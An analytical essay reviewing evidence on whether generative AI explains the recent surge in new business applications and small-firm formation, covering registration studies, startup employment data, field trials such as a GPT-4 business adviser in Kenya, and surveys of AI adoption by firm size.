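Americans filed 501,609 applications to start businesses in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above half a million, according to the US Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. The monthly average had already risen from about 290,000 in 2019 to about 450,000 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so roughly three-quarters of the rise since 2019 came before most people had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). That timing fits badly with the explanation in Duprey (2026), *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, which suggests that AI may be the reason for the high numbers.

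An application is also only a request for a tax number, which is free and takes minutes online, so it doesn't show that a business has started. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of October's applications, about one in 18, to become businesses with a payroll within a year. The rest include people who get a tax number and lose interest, but also people such as a designer who runs a profitable company with AI and no staff. The payroll figure therefore leaves out the kind of firm that cheap AI labour should make possible.

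### Comparing the more exposed with the less exposed

Nobody can rerun 2023 without ChatGPT. Researchers instead compare places, industries or people that are better and worse placed to use generative AI, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a district full of programmers goes from 20 new firms a quarter to 30, while a similar district with few programmers goes from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is

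(30 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 6 firms a quarter.

This assumes that both districts would have gained four without ChatGPT. Researchers can check whether the two followed the same trend before November 2022, but not whether they would have continued to.

Several other things changed at about the same time. Some industries were still recovering from the pandemic. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which hurt startups that relied on investors. A city with many AI engineers may also have had a local technology boom, with subsidies and eager investors, that would have produced new firms even if founders hadn't used chatbots.

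The estimated effect also depends on whether researchers measure changes in counts or percentages. Suppose a business district has 40 new firms a quarter, a nearby suburb has 5, and both figures rise by 15%. The district gains 6 new firms a quarter and the suburb 0.75, so a researcher who compares counts will find an effect of about 5 firms, while one who compares percentages will find none.

The method also measures only the gap in registrations between districts, so the estimate would be zero if AI helped everyone equally. When a founder registers in the programmers' district instead of the one next door, the gap grows by two even though no extra firm has been founded.

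### Twelve million Chinese registrations

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used the records of 12.8 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. The records leave out sole traders, who probably include many of the founders with the least money. Cai and colleagues divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres each. In 10,183 of them, about 6%, somebody had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which they took as a sign that people there knew how to use AI. They compared these hexagons with others in the same city during the same quarter, so a subsidy or lockdown that affected a whole city equally would not distort the result.

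| Type of firm | Change in new firms per area per quarter, relative to areas without AI patents |
|---|---|
| All | +5.0 |
| Small (registered capital below 1 million yuan, about $140,000) | +7.7 |
| Large | −3.1 |

The increase in the first row amounts to about 410,000 extra firms over eight quarters, or 6.0% of all firms registered in China after ChatGPT's release. The increase was largest in retail and business services, while registrations in construction and manufacturing changed little or fell.

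The new small firms were also more likely to have first-time founders. In areas with AI patents, the share of small-firm founders who had started another company in the previous three years fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to other areas. Cai and colleagues also found smaller founding teams, but the difference was only one executive for every 62 new firms.

The 6.0% depends a good deal on a few areas with very many registrations. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values, the gain fell from 5.0 firms to between 2.5 and 3.7, which would be 3.0% to 4.4% of new firms.

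A harder problem is that the study counted firms instead of comparing percentage changes. The areas with AI patents are mostly in big cities, where many more firms start. Across China, registrations of small firms rose from 2.01 million before ChatGPT to 3.53 million after it, while those of large firms fell from 3.62 million to 2.94 million. The rise in small-firm registrations was about 2.2 times the fall in large-firm registrations. The estimates for the AI areas imply a ratio of about 2.5, which is close to what we would expect if registrations of each size of firm had changed by the same percentage everywhere and the AI areas had simply started with more of them.

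Cai and colleagues ran several tests with substitute labels. When they labelled areas at random, the effect disappeared, but areas picked at random are no busier than the rest, so this test can't rule out the problem. Areas with unusually many patents outside AI showed almost no effect, which is better evidence for their view. But areas that had more startups before 2019 than their AI patents would predict also gained small firms and lost large ones. The gain was only 1.2 small firms per area, but this label can cover up to half of all areas, including many quiet ones, so a smaller average is to be expected.

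The timing also makes ChatGPT's effect hard to separate from the end of China's zero-COVID policy, which came in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Comparing areas within the same city accounts for any recovery the whole city shared, but a crowded shopping district may have recovered more strongly than a suburb. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese companies could not open their own chatbots to the general public until the end of August 2023. Cai and colleagues point out that professionals gained access earlier through foreign accounts and proxies, but the national shift towards small firms began soon after the end of 2022, which seems early for ordinary shopkeepers to have been using chatbots.

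Registered capital is also an odd measure of size, because it is the sum that shareholders promise to put in, and for years they could promise a large amount and pay it decades later. A law passed in December 2023 required owners of new companies to pay within five years. This gave them a good reason to promise less, but it can explain only the later part of the shift.

The study is therefore strong evidence that Chinese founders shifted towards smaller companies from 2023, but much weaker evidence of what share of those companies was founded because of AI.

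### New firms in American industries

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, compared industries instead of places and measured percentage changes. They estimated how much of each industry's work AI could help with by combining the industry's mix of jobs with data Anthropic publishes on which work tasks people use its Claude models for. Software came near the top, car manufacturing in the middle and mining near the bottom.

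They found that the number of new firms grew over 20% more in industries with above-median exposure than in the rest, using a commercial database that sorts businesses into narrow industries. In the Census Bureau's data on applications, which cover only about twenty broad sectors, the gap was 3.8%. Broad sectors make the comparison less precise, since one of them contains both software design and vets. But the smaller gap is still a reason not to treat 20% as the growth in American startups. The 20% is the difference in growth between two groups of industries, with small and large industries weighted equally.

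The gap opened in late 2022 and has widened since. To account for the pandemic, Bena and colleagues left out 2020, which made their results slightly stronger. The results did not change when they let the industries with the most closures in 2020 and 2021 follow a separate trend. Higher interest rates should have held back software startups more than most, so if anything they probably make the estimate too low. Investors' enthusiasm for AI is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it favours the same industries.

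All of the growth came from firms that started below their industry's usual size. The number of larger entrants did not change. Growth was also stronger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states with most of the venture capital. That supports the idea that founders now need less money and fewer local specialists.

Bena and colleagues also found that, among the startups founded since 2023 that they could classify, 43% sold products that depend on generative AI. Among all companies selling such products, including older ones, only about 1% build their own core models or infrastructure. About 44% rely heavily on outside models, 51% moderately and 5% only slightly. Almost all of these firms are therefore vulnerable to a squeeze by a dominant AI supplier.

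### Fewer jobs in existing startups

A startup that already existed in 2022 could use AI to grow, to cut staff, or both. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. The average startup had 11 employees, about $700,000 in annual sales and $3 million from investors. They used the jobs at each startup just before ChatGPT came out to estimate the share of its employees' tasks that AI could do.

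Their headline figures describe a startup where AI could do every task, compared with one where it could do none. The average share was 31%, so the effect on a typical startup is much smaller. The right-hand column scales their estimates down to that level:

| Outcome after ChatGPT | AI could do all tasks | AI could do 31% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −7.5% | −2.4% |
| Chance of raising venture capital | +21% | +6.5% |
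| Total money raised | about +50% | about +13% |
| Chance of being among the top sellers per employee | about +20% | about +6% |

For a company with 11 employees, 2.4% is about a quarter of one job. The cuts fell mostly on junior staff who did routine work. They were much deeper where the founder had a computer science degree (19% for a startup where AI could do everything) than where the founder did not (3% to 5%). This suggests that AI saves the most labour for people who already have technical skills.

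The startups most open to AI also added 64% more code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A startup can add code without improving its product, especially when AI writes the code, so the sales figures are more convincing. However, Gupta and colleagues could match fewer than half of the startups to sales data.

Venture capital firms that had specialised in the most affected markets responded by making 7% or 8% more first investments, which were about 12% smaller. In those markets, the number of new startups rose by about 6%, and they began with fewer people. Total startup employment hardly changed, because the new companies added about as many jobs as older startups cut.

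Bena and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about jobs, finding that employment in firms less than two years old grew 7.4% more in exposed industries and average pay grew about 5% more. The two results are compatible because new firms hired people while startups a few years older let people go, and Gupta and colleagues counted both.

The people who lost their jobs did not become founders in noticeable numbers. About half of those who left the affected startups were still out of work six months later, and many took jobs that paid less. Bena and colleagues likewise found no sign that new founders came from shrinking companies; founders came more often from fast-growing ones. So laid-off programmers who lacked better options probably don't explain the rise in new firms. But this also means that AI has so far given the people it displaced few opportunities to advance.

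### Solo founders and teams

If AI can stand in for a co-founder, more people should be launching products alone. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) tested this in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, using 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and other users vote on it. Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and were nearly double the 2022 level by 2025.

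By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches since 2022. The increase was largest in fields where teams used to dominate, such as financial software. Another result from the same study suggests a more modest change, since teams' share of all launches was only two percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before it. The first figure is for 2025 alone and the second averages almost three years, but they differ enough that the 90% should not be cited without the other.

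Teams did better in the daily rankings:

| Teams' share of launches | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of the day | 50% | 53% |
| Top 30 of the day | 38% | 40% |

The gain in the top 10 went mainly to teams of four or more. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI makes it easier to start alone but doesn't replace the mixture of knowledge in a good team. That may be true, but rankings are a poor way to tell, because the number of places is fixed however many good products people launch. If the number of solo launches doubles and solo founders' share of the top 10 falls from 50% to 47%, each solo founder's chance of a place falls by more than half, even if the products are better than before. Larger teams can also ask more friends to vote for their product than a solo founder can.

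Before ChatGPT, 95.1% of solo products had no further release on Product Hunt within a year, and afterwards this rose to 97%. Kim and colleagues interpret the increase as a move towards quick experiments, but the high share before ChatGPT is more striking than the increase. Founders can also improve a product for years without announcing it on Product Hunt, so these figures don't show how many of the products survived.

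### Who works at AI-native startups

The studies so far mostly assign exposure to AI by a firm's industry or location. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, looked directly at startups built around AI. They compared these AI-native firms with others from the same industry and year, using data on companies from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises startups, and on a wider set of American firms with venture capital.

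AI-native firms were 25% smaller. The share of engineers on their staff was 13% higher, and the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued them about as highly as the larger firms, so their valuation per employee was higher.

The 25% comes from the Y Combinator companies. In the wider sample the difference was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* The simple averages are much further apart, at 13 employees against 42, but most of that gap disappears once Kim and Koning compare firms of the same age and industry. They also caution that they have found a correlation. Founders who want a small company may choose to work on AI. Investors in these years were also willing to pay a lot for AI companies, so a high valuation is weak evidence of high earnings.

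AI-native firms named tools such as GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other startups did, but firms that mentioned the tools more were not smaller once other differences were taken into account. Firms that built AI into the product they sold had about ten fewer employees. FazeShift, for example, has ten people and sells software that handles a client's invoicing and debt collection. On this evidence, a business that only gives its staff AI tools, such as a bakery whose bookkeeper uses a chatbot, should not expect the same savings.

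These firms mostly hire experienced workers. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that the share of senior workers was 20% higher, and quotes Kim and Koning describing the staff as disproportionately male, based in Silicon Valley and educated at elite institutions. Fortune (2026) adds that employees more often had advanced degrees and came from prestigious employers.

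Fewer junior jobs at startups could reduce upward mobility, because these jobs have been one way to learn how to run a company. People without connections would lose some of that training unless AI can teach them the same things. However, Y Combinator turns away most applicants, and venture capitalists have long favoured graduates of famous universities, so we can learn little about ordinary founders from data on the startups they fund.

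Bena and colleagues find that in the industries most exposed to AI, founders since 2023 have had slightly less formal education than before and were less likely to have been managers. They were more likely to come from jobs such as programming and to describe themselves as skilled in AI. They earned about the same in their previous jobs as other founders, and the share of women did not change.

Together with the results on founders with computer science degrees, this suggests that AI has so far replaced business partners more than technical experts. An engineer who knows little about marketing or raising money can now start a company more easily. There is less evidence that AI has helped people with an idea but no technical skill, although Dana Snyder's charity software is one example. Most of these data end in 2024 or 2025, and coding agents have become much better since then, so newer cohorts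 may look different.

### Surviving, earning and taking customers

A boom in new firms does little for founders if most of the firms soon close. About a fifth of new American businesses with employees close within a year, and about half within five. A company founded just after ChatGPT's release will not be five years old until the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether firms founded since then will last longer than earlier ones. A shorter average life would not necessarily be bad, because founders can afford to try several times if a failed attempt costs $4,000 instead of $400,000.

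The evidence on earnings is a little better. Gupta and colleagues found higher sales per employee, and Bena and colleagues found more jobs and higher pay in very young firms. Inactive registrations could not produce these results. But low headcounts do not always mean low costs. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, writes that AI-native startups are spending as much money as ever, or more, because they spend their payroll savings on AI. Walker works for Carta, which sells software to startups and sees many of their accounts. If Carta's customers are typical, AI has changed what startups buy but has not let them compete without investors, at least among those that want to grow fast.

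A few very small companies have very large sales. Gamma, which makes AI software for creating presentations, announced in November 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with about 50 employees, or about $2 million per employee. The revenue figure is the company's own, and it projects current subscriptions over a year rather than counting money already earned. Gamma had also raised about $20 million from investors by then, so its founders did have capital.

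One such case proves that 50 people can run a business of that size, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or whether AI made the difference. In the 2000s, before generative AI, Markus Frind built the dating site Plenty of Fish almost alone and took in millions of dollars a year from advertising. To show that AI has changed the odds, researchers would have to count the companies that reach, say, $1 million in sales per employee, and compare that number with how many tried.

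Evidence is scarcest on whether small firms are taking business from large ones. Menlo Ventures estimated in 2025 that startups received 63% of what businesses spent on AI applications, up from 36% a year earlier. That is a gain against established software companies, though Menlo invests in startups and has a reason to emphasise it. Those startups also include the developer of the coding tool Cursor, which raised more than $2 billion in 2025. A company like that is new but not small, so its success offers little encouragement to a small business such as a furniture maker.

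In most other industries, AI could have brought in thousands of new firms without the largest companies losing a noticeable share of their sales. Bena and colleagues found no significant change in employment at older firms in the exposed industries, which suggests that the new firms had not yet taken much business from them. The US Economic Census reports what share of each industry's sales goes to its four largest firms. It last covered 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and will next cover 2027.

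## Field experiments and surveys: which small businesses gain from AI?

Registration data can show that new firms appeared where AI is most useful, but not how AI affected any one of them. Randomised trials are better for measuring those effects because they assign AI to businesses at random.

A trial of this kind can't show what happens once every rival has AI too. Suppose two cafés on the same street each sell 100 lunches a day, and only one gets an AI adviser. That café improves its menu and takes ten customers a day from the other. Researchers comparing the two would report a gain of 22% (110 lunches against 90), yet the street still sells 200 lunches. If both cafés had the adviser, perhaps neither would gain. Trials that spread their participants over many towns and trades seldom compare direct rivals, but the businesses that gain may still be taking customers from others outside the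 trial.

### An AI adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on small businesses in Kenya from May to November 2023. They recruited 640 owners, in trades from farming to car washing. Half got a WhatsApp contact for GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got an online training guide. The researchers report in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that four in five owners had never used generative AI.

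On average, the adviser made no measurable difference to revenue or profit. But the half of businesses that had performed worst before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it. The stronger half did about 15% better, though Otis and colleagues say only that these owners "may have benefited". The researchers are more confident that the adviser affected the two halves differently.

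Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weak performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise, while strong performers picked ideas that suited their own business. For example, one car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and a cybercafé owner rented out gaming accessories.

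A small price cut can take away much of the profit on each sale. A car wash that charges $5 and spends $4 on each car makes $1 per car. If it lowers the price by 10%, it makes 50 cents per car and has to wash twice as many cars to earn the same profit. GPT-4 could have explained this to anyone who asked, but an owner who doesn't see the danger has no reason to ask. This supports the earlier doubt about whether founders without skills can judge the expert work they rent.

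The trial tested advice rather than labour. The adviser could not keep the accounts, answer customers or build a website, tasks that current AI can do to some extent.

### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 startups that had joined an online programme at the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. All of them had access to AI. According to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, each startup got about $25,000 in credits and software, plus three hours of technical classes a week. The 255 treated startups also spent an hour a week studying companies that had reorganised their work around AI, such as Gamma and FazeShift. The other 260 spent that hour on ordinary lessons about starting a business.

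| Outcome | Startups that studied the cases, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Ways of using AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital that founders wanted | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for staff | No change |

Since the comparison group had the same AI, this trial is closer than the Kenyan one to a market in which every rival has the tool. Firms with equal access still differed widely, because many founders didn't know what to do with AI beyond drafting text and answering customers. Knowledge of other uses may soon spread, since a few hours of case studies were enough to teach it and competitors can read them too.

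The revenue figure depends heavily on the most successful startups. Kim, Kim and Koning found the largest gains at the 90th percentile and above. For example, if 90 startups earned $1,000 each and ten earned $10,000 each, raising the top ten to about $27,000 each would make total revenue 1.9 times as high, even if the others gained nothing. The amounts were also small. One success story in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, is a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000, from four customers, during the programme.

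The founders who studied the cases wanted about $220,000 less from investors than the others did. If that was 39.5% less, the others wanted about $557,000 on average and those who studied the cases about $337,000. So even founders with free AI and good instruction planned to raise far more than most people could find without investors. These figures are what founders said they wanted, not what they spent, and weeks of reading about lean AI companies may have inclined some to name a lower figure.

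The trial was also short. In their registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the researchers said they would check which startups were still operating six months after the programme, but their March 2026 paper came too early to include that check.

### Have stronger models changed who gains?

In Kenya, the owners who were already behind lost ground, but this didn't happen in the startup trial, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a blogger's close reading of the paper. Founders without a technical background gained about as much as those with one, and startups that were doing well at the beginning gained no more overall than the rest. The effect on winning customers was strongest among startups that had no customers yet. The most successful startups still pulled far ahead of the others, but their early results didn't predict which ones would.

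The startups had competent founders and free training, and more than half had already launched a product. None of them was much like a struggling car wash, so this result should not be credited to better models.

For *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025) ran randomised trials covering millions of users and products on a large cross-border shopping platform. The first version of the paper reported that smaller and newer sellers gained disproportionately. The platform decided how to use the AI, so sellers did not have to choose between good and bad advice. This fits the explanation from Kenya that the gap there came from that choice.

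AI might also teach people to choose better. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, while 16 who didn't scored 60.5%. The comparison group was so small that two or three unusual students could account for much of the gap, and a good plan doesn't guarantee a good business.

Stronger models could help weak owners or hurt them. A 2026 model that can read the car wash's accounts might show the owner that a price cut would halve the profit. Such warnings would help weak owners most. But an agent that carries out its owner's decisions can also carry out bad ones faster. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give some owners an old model and similar owners a new one, then compare the results. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

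More evidence on ordinary businesses is coming. Cirera's *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes a trial with 600 unregistered firms, whose final survey is planned for 2027. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) is a registered trial, led from a university in Chile, of a short online course. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs*, small and medium-sized firms attend a half-day workshop, and researchers then test whether further support gets them to use AI.

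### Are small firms catching up?

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from an international association for small business, gives these OECD figures:

| Size of firm | Used AI in 2023 | Used AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The gap in AI use between small and large firms grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025, although large firms went from being 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI to only three times as likely. The most useful measure may be how many years smaller firms are behind. In 2025 medium-sized firms had almost reached the level large firms had reached in 2023, and small firms were still well below it. The OECD expects the gap to keep growing until 2030 unless governments do more to help, according to Kommersant's *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость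 внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026).

American data are more recent. In U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The smallest firms have moved since then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence*, averaged the Bureau's six latest surveys up to October:

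| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

In May the figures were just under 20% for the smallest firms and 37% for the largest, so the gap has stayed at about 17 points. Firms with one to four employees are now slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. They may use AI in place of staff, or more of them may be consultants and designers, who would use it whatever the size of their firm.

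Part of the gap in AI use between large and small firms exists because a large firm has more people who might use it. If every worker independently had a 5% chance of using AI, 23% of five-person firms and 92% of fifty-person firms would have at least one user. A higher adoption rate among large firms therefore doesn't prove that their workers use AI more.

Estimates of overall use also vary enormously:

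- Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put it at 18% of American firms around the end of 2025, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its employees.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI.
- FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), based on payments, reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September.
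- Among small and medium-sized firms, OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* gives 31% for generative AI, while Entnerd's *AI takes hold in SMEs* reports a later OECD survey in which 61% used at least one application with AI in it.

These surveys used different questions and covered different firms, so firm sizes can be compared reliably only within a single survey. The Census survey is the most representative of American employers, but only about 10% of the businesses contacted for its special AI questions responded. It also excludes businesses with no employees, so it misses solo founders.

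AI has not yet changed most firms very much. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They predicted a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% fall in employment over the next three years.

Firms' answers to the Census Bureau about jobs are similar. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest saw no change, with little variation by firm size. *Empowering Small Business* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, claims that AI use is leading to job growth at small firms. But growing firms may be more willing to try new tools, and the Census answers give little support for a large effect.

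How widely a firm uses AI may matter more than whether it uses AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer areas of the business, and that firms with broader use performed better commercially. This agrees with the startup trial, but the better-performing firms in the survey may just have had more time and money to experiment. Broader use was also associated with job cuts.

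### Has AI investment made large firms larger?

Before ChatGPT, AI apparently favoured large firms. Economists used American job advertisements and millions of résumés to see which firms hired workers with AI skills between 2010 and 2018. Sales grew about 20% more at firms that invested substantially more in AI than others. This growth came mostly from firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. The firms grew mainly by bringing out new products rather than by making existing ones more cheaply.

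*Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics* (Gozen, Gunes and Karaca, 2025) also found that American firms with AI talent had higher sales, an association that was especially strong for exporters. Even in high-technology industries, only about 1% of workers had AI-related skills.

That scarcity is a reason not to apply these results to today. In the 2010s, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists and supply its own data, which large firms could do more easily. Now a shop can pay $20 a month for a model that someone else has trained. Large firms still have more data and more products to apply AI to, but a firm no longer needs to be large to get it. If AI still favoured large firms as strongly, they should be taking sales from small firms in the industries that use it most. The next Economic Census could show whether they are.

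### Four million people with a business question

OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. OpenAI counted users rather than businesses, and identified them by what they used ChatGPT for. The announcement gives no minimum amount of use, so someone who asked once for a bakery name may count the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day to run a shop.

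About 71% already had a business, and the rest were planning one. That makes about 2.8 million active owners and others running businesses, against roughly 36 million small businesses in the country. Most of them were not technology founders:

| Type of business | Share of active users |
|---|---|
| Professional and agency services | 22% |
| Retail and online shops | 21% |
| Home services and trades | 12% |
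| Health and beauty | 11% |
| Food and hospitality | 8% |

OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it benefits if people think of the product as a first employee. Its figures measure demand for ChatGPT, but not whether the businesses using it earned more. People with a running business made up 67% of the entrepreneurs on the free plan and 81% of those on the most expensive one. OpenAI infers that people want AI more once they use it in commercial work. An equally good explanation is that people who already have customers can afford the subscription.

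The people who could gain most from cheap expertise are less likely to use AI. The OECD (2026) found gaps of about 21 percentage points in AI use between people with high and low education, and between those with high and low incomes.

### What founders still lack

Small firms find it harder to win customers than to write code. In the startup trial, the case studies led founders to complete more internal tasks, such as building products and financial models, but did not change how much time-consuming outside work they did, such as interviewing customers and pitching to investors. Established owners use AI largely to attract business. In a survey of 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, reported in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026), 64% used AI to write marketing material and only 15% used it for programming.

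A survey by Wilbur Labs, which builds startups, suggests the same. BriefGlance's *Founders Face AI Threat as Startup Failure Realities Endure* reports that 54% of founders who had failed said understanding market demand was their most important lesson. The share who blamed failure mainly on running out of money fell from 38% in 2023 to 25% in 2026. This could mean AI has made money less of an obstacle, but founders' explanations of their own failures are weak evidence.

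Credit still matters to anyone who needs equipment, stock or a deposit on a shop. In Nigeria, a government competition gave entrepreneurs grants averaging almost $50,000 and chose many of the winners by lottery. The economist David McKenzie reported in 2017 that a grant raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. The Kenyan adviser cost a tiny fraction of that, so the comparison is hardly fair, but the Nigerian result suggests that money can help a new firm in ways that advice can't.

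AI can help with the paperwork for a licence, but firms still need the licence. About a tenth of active owners' ChatGPT use concerns legal and compliance questions. Roughly a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and a founder who wants to open a pharmacy has to find a pharmacist even if an AI can answer questions about drugs. The Indonesian trial will test whether digital tools and reminders persuade informal firms to register, which can be a condition for getting a bank loan.

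The owner also remains responsible for the AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Mistakes elsewhere can be much more expensive. One startup in the INSEAD programme used AI as a clinical affairs specialist to plan medical trials. *The Mapping Problem* criticises this because a misread regulation could go unnoticed without an expert to check the work.

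Suppose a small firm's AI tax adviser handles 1,000 returns a year and one in 500 leads to a claim for $20,000. The expected cost is $40,000 a year, ten times what the founder of the dental scheduling business would pay for AI labour. A firm with 100,000 returns can expect about 200 claims a year and include their cost in its prices. The small firm might have no claims one year and five the next, and unless it can buy insurance, a bad year could put it out of business.
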